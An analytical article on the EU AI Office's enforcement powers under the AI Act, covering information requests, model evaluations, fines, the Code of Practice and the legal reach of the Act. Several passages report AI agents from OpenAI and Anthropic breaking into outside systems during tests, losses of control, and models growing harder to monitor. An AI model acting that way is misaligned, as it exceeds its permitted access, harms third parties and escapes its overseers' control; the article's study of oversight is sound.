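The European Commission can make a developer hand over a model for testing, which neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart can do. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes, keep a model off the European market and impose fines. By early December it had publicly used only its power to demand documents.

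The duties behind them took effect a year earlier. Under Article 53 of the Act, developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, to test them, reduce risks such as loss of control or large cyberattacks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance, according to EUbusiness.

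### From a question to a ban

The powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. They form an escalation ladder of the kind Ayres and Braithwaite described.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It needs them to judge whether the developer complies |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | The answers are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
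| Corrective measures | 93 | Require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk | To require risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious concern |
| Market restriction | 93 | Require the developer to limit sales, withdraw the model or recall it | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to reply |

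The Office first talks to the developer. It prefers these "technical compliance dialogues" and plans to use its powers where the dialogues are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The second step goes furthest beyond what other governments can do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators something similar in September, but the Commission can compel it. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' work, so the company cannot learn the test questions. A developer may object that an expert is not independent, but it cannot choose the expert itself, the way OpenAI chose its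 four assessors.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Oddly, it omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can make the developer reduce a systemic risk. It can require a withdrawal or recall without an evaluation, though a court would probably expect strong evidence. The Commission can also accept a developer's own commitments, make them binding and close the matter.

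Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power the Act did not grant.

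Even this is less power than American regulators had over Volkswagen. A developer needs no certificate to release an AI model in Europe, so the Commission has to justify stopping its release. A ban would also apply only to European sales, so it would not have stopped the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The largest possible fine

Take a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. The most it can pay for an infringement is

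0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Below that turnover the fixed limit is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million instead of €3 million, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million per violation, whatever the developer's size.

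Suppose that complying costs the larger developer €100 million a year. If it expects the maximum fine of €1.2 billion, the deterrence condition holds once the chance of being caught and fined exceeds 100 ÷ 1,200, or one in twelve. Regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the developer expects a fine of €120 million, the size of X's fine under the Digital Services Act, the chance has to exceed 100 ÷ 120, or five in six. The size of past fines may therefore matter to a company as much as the legal maximum.

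The same maximum fine applies whether a developer breaks the rules, gives false or incomplete answers, refuses access or ignores a measure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the current text of Article 101 has no such exception. A lower maximum would let a developer with something serious to hide save money by refusing to answer.

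Before it can fine anyone, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for developers of systemic-risk models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must write a framework before release that lists the risks they look for, what triggers a test, how they will reduce the risks and who is responsible. They must update it after incidents or major changes to the model.

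The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show how they comply, while companies such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, must show compliance another way. EUbusiness reported that the Office promised to work closely with developers, especially signatories, during the first year. Signing therefore gave a developer more informal discussion with the Office before any formal request.

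Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine, without specifying whether they count for or against the developer. A developer that kept its commitments could reasonably ask for a lower fine, but the Commission could use the written commitments as a standard for judging a developer that broke them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Each company still writes its own framework, as developers do under California's SB 53. Under that law, the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed over what OpenAI's framework meant. The Commission is better placed than California to settle such a dispute because it can examine the model and doesn't have to rely on the developer's account.

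### Asking for Mythos

In the spring of 2026 the Commission still had to ask AI companies for access to their models. European officials wanted to know what Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, could do. By May they had met with the company four or five times but had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether it had requested access, he avoided the question.

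OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. KFGO reported that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and member states about giving trusted European organisations cyberdefence tools.

Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos, although it had no legal power over Anthropic either. The Commission had not decided which of its departments would use OpenAI's model, and Regnier gave no details of how it would keep such a model secure. Anthropic therefore had a reason to be cautious besides any wish to avoid scrutiny. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, by June. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member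 of the European Parliament that such access would be mandatory from August where the Commission needed it.

### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already been sent them. The Commission announced the requests on 1 September (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

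One set of questions went to the makers of some of the most advanced models and was about safety. It covered how developers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how developers monitor them after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. It consisted of requests for the summaries and an explanation of how the companies follow EU copyright law.

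The second group was easy to find, because anyone can see that a company has published nothing. The Office asked these companies why. New York City did not ask this of employers under its hiring law, though it could see that most had published nothing. The Office had a harder task with the safety questions, since only the developers know most of the answers.

The Commission has not named the recipients, and it sent them questions rather than enforcement findings, as Nemko Digital points out.

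The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term with a specific meaning elsewhere in EU law. In competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request from the Commission but can be fined for a false answer. If the Commission adopts a formal decision instead, the company must reply. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes the same distinction in its rules on AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model.

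Article 91 makes no such distinction for the models themselves. A developer "shall supply" what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. On the plain text, then, a developer must answer even a simple request. A developer that ignored one could argue that the request's title led it to think a reply was voluntary, but the Commission could remove that argument by calling its next request a decision.

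### Questions about the agent incidents

According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before announcing them. OpenAI's warning can only have been short, because the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and made this public the next day. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests.

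On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had sent both companies requests for information. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Virkkunen confirmed the requests at a summit in Dublin and described questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August safety questions covered the same subjects, so she may have been revealing who had received them. Punto Informatico, however, presents the requests as following the advice of the Office's scientific panel, which met Virkkunen on 9 October.

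Journalists, including Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, called this an investigation. The word is fair in its ordinary sense, but the Commission had not announced formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's figures support these reports.

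No reply from either company had become public by early December, and the Commission had announced no evaluation of their models. California had received its reports of more than 80 losses of control by mid-November and gone to court. The Commission has stronger powers than California's emergency office, but it has not yet shown that it can get fuller answers.

### Whether the Act covers a test

The Commission may have no right to some of these answers. The Act imposes duties on developers that place a model on the EU market, but exempts research, testing and development before that point. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent had been put into service because it had escaped from a test.

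An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Office would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official believed this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy but is weaker as a reading of the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others in the course of business, and a developer whose agent breaks into a company has not supplied it in that sense. On this reading, a developer's duty to contain its models would also begin only after one had escaped. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

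The Commission has better arguments. One of the two models in OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a product, and the American limits on its release had ended before the attack began. If OpenAI was selling Sol in Europe by then, it had to assess Sol's risks and report serious incidents involving it, even if the testing was exempt. This argument does not cover the unreleased research model that caused most of the damage.

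The Act also applies during development in one respect, because a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) draws on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, to explain that a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Models that a company uses purely internally are an exception, unless they are models with systemic risk.

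That recital is the best support for applying the rules to powerful models that a laboratory uses only for its own work, such as writing code. However, a recital helps a court interpret the law but cannot create a duty by itself. It is also unclear whether a company that uses a model in its California offices has put anything into service in the EU.

A court may have to decide whether the Act applies, but only if someone contests it. A developer that thinks the Act does not apply could refuse to answer the Commission's questions, and the Commission would then have to fine it or give up. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep cooperating, they avoid that dispute, and the limits of the Act stay uncertain for the next company.

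### Who can set the Office in motion

The Office can act on its own initiative, and the Act gives some outsiders a formal way to prompt it. The European Commission describes the main routes in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and *AI Act complaints tool*.

| Who | What they can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build on another developer's model | Complain that the developer has broken Articles 53 to 55 | They must give their names, and the model must be on the EU market |
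| The scientific panel, 60 independent experts | Send an alert about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, or ask the Commission to request information | It advises and cannot act itself |
| People who work with a developer | Report a violation, anonymously if they wish | They need a professional connection to the developer |
| Anyone else | Complain about AI systems that the Office supervises | They cannot use the tool for complaints about Articles 53 to 55 |

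The last row leaves out most people an unsafe model could harm. If an escaped agent stole a customer's data, the customer could not use the complaints tool to argue that the developer had neglected its safety duties. Hugging Face itself could file a formal complaint only if it built a product on OpenAI's model, and then only about a model on the European market. Anyone can write to the Office, but a company whose formal complaint led to proceedings also has a right to be heard before the Commission closes them.

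Whistleblowers have gained the most. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act against retaliation, according to eucrim. Before that, they depended on the Office to keep their identities secret. The Office aims to tell whistleblowers within three months what it has done about their reports, or within six in exceptional cases. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* notes that the Office's reporting tool is open to contractors as well as employees, whereas SB 53 protects only employees. However, the legal protection takes effect through national laws in the EU, so it may do little for people who work outside Europe, as most of those who build frontier models do.

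At the October meeting, members of the panel warned that leading laboratories were building more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Euronews. This warning was not necessarily a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation, and no formal alert is publicly known.

### The Office's staff and skills

In June the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Virkkunen told the Parliament. The unit that supervises the most advanced models and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people in August, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts to them in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Policymakers and AI experts had already questioned whether the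 Office had enough staff for its growing duties.

The Office has hired some well-regarded specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions recruits from Oxford, Google and Britain's AISI, but found the posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the safety unit vacant. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also invited bids for outside technical help, including a contract on evaluating AI agents.

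Using outside experts creates a conflict of interest. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with developers, because private evaluators get access that way. The regulation does not exclude them automatically, but a developer facing a bad result would have grounds to object. The Commission may have to pass over experienced evaluators to find ones with no ties to developers.

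For now, the AI Office relies mostly on what developers tell it, including which models count as the most advanced, since developers know best how much computation they have used. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Office can already demand the access needed for such checks, but it has not announced using this power.

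### Pressure from Washington

The American government can also limit the Office's access to models. In June, the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and European users lost both. According to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), the Commission responded that measures against the risks of advanced AI "should not be discriminatory against partners", and Virkkunen said Europe was not a security risk. The directive covered all foreign nationals, so it would presumably have barred most of the Commission's evaluators. A developer that received an Article 92 request during such a ban would have to break either American or European law. This conflict has not arisen, but nothing in the Act would prevent it.

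The political pressure began earlier. The Justice Department had already supported X's appeal against its fine, and the Office's powers took effect days after the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. There is no public evidence that Washington has stopped the Office from taking a particular step, but officials still have to consider that a fine on an American AI developer could lead to a trade dispute. They are also seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hope that the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections will make this easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

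### Faster enforcement or continued access

The open letter's signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, want the Commission to escalate from requests to its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their main evidence is that in 2026 models gained dangerous hacking abilities and agents attacked European computer systems. They also argue that enforcement would help European companies.

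Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as happened with the EU's data protection law. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a fine. Some people worry that strict rules will leave European companies further behind American and Chinese rivals. In Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, another specialist, Antonija Vojnović, doubts that the Act will change much.

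The more serious objection to a ban is that Europe could lose access to leading models. Companies outside the EU provide over 80% of its digital products and services, by the EU's own estimate, and Europe has no developer that could replace the leading American models. If the Commission banned one, European hospitals, software firms and security teams would lose it while their competitors and attackers elsewhere kept it. A developer that expected a long dispute might also release its next model in Europe late or not at all. The Commission and the developers both know this, which makes the threat of a ban less convincing.

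The objection hardly applies to evaluations, because testing a model does not take it away from anyone. The Commission also needs an evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. The main burdens are that the developer has to trust the Office with its weights or internal systems, and the Office has to find people able to do the work. Evaluating a released model would also avoid the dispute over internal testing. If the Commission had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in the autumn, it could have checked some of OpenAI's answers for itself.
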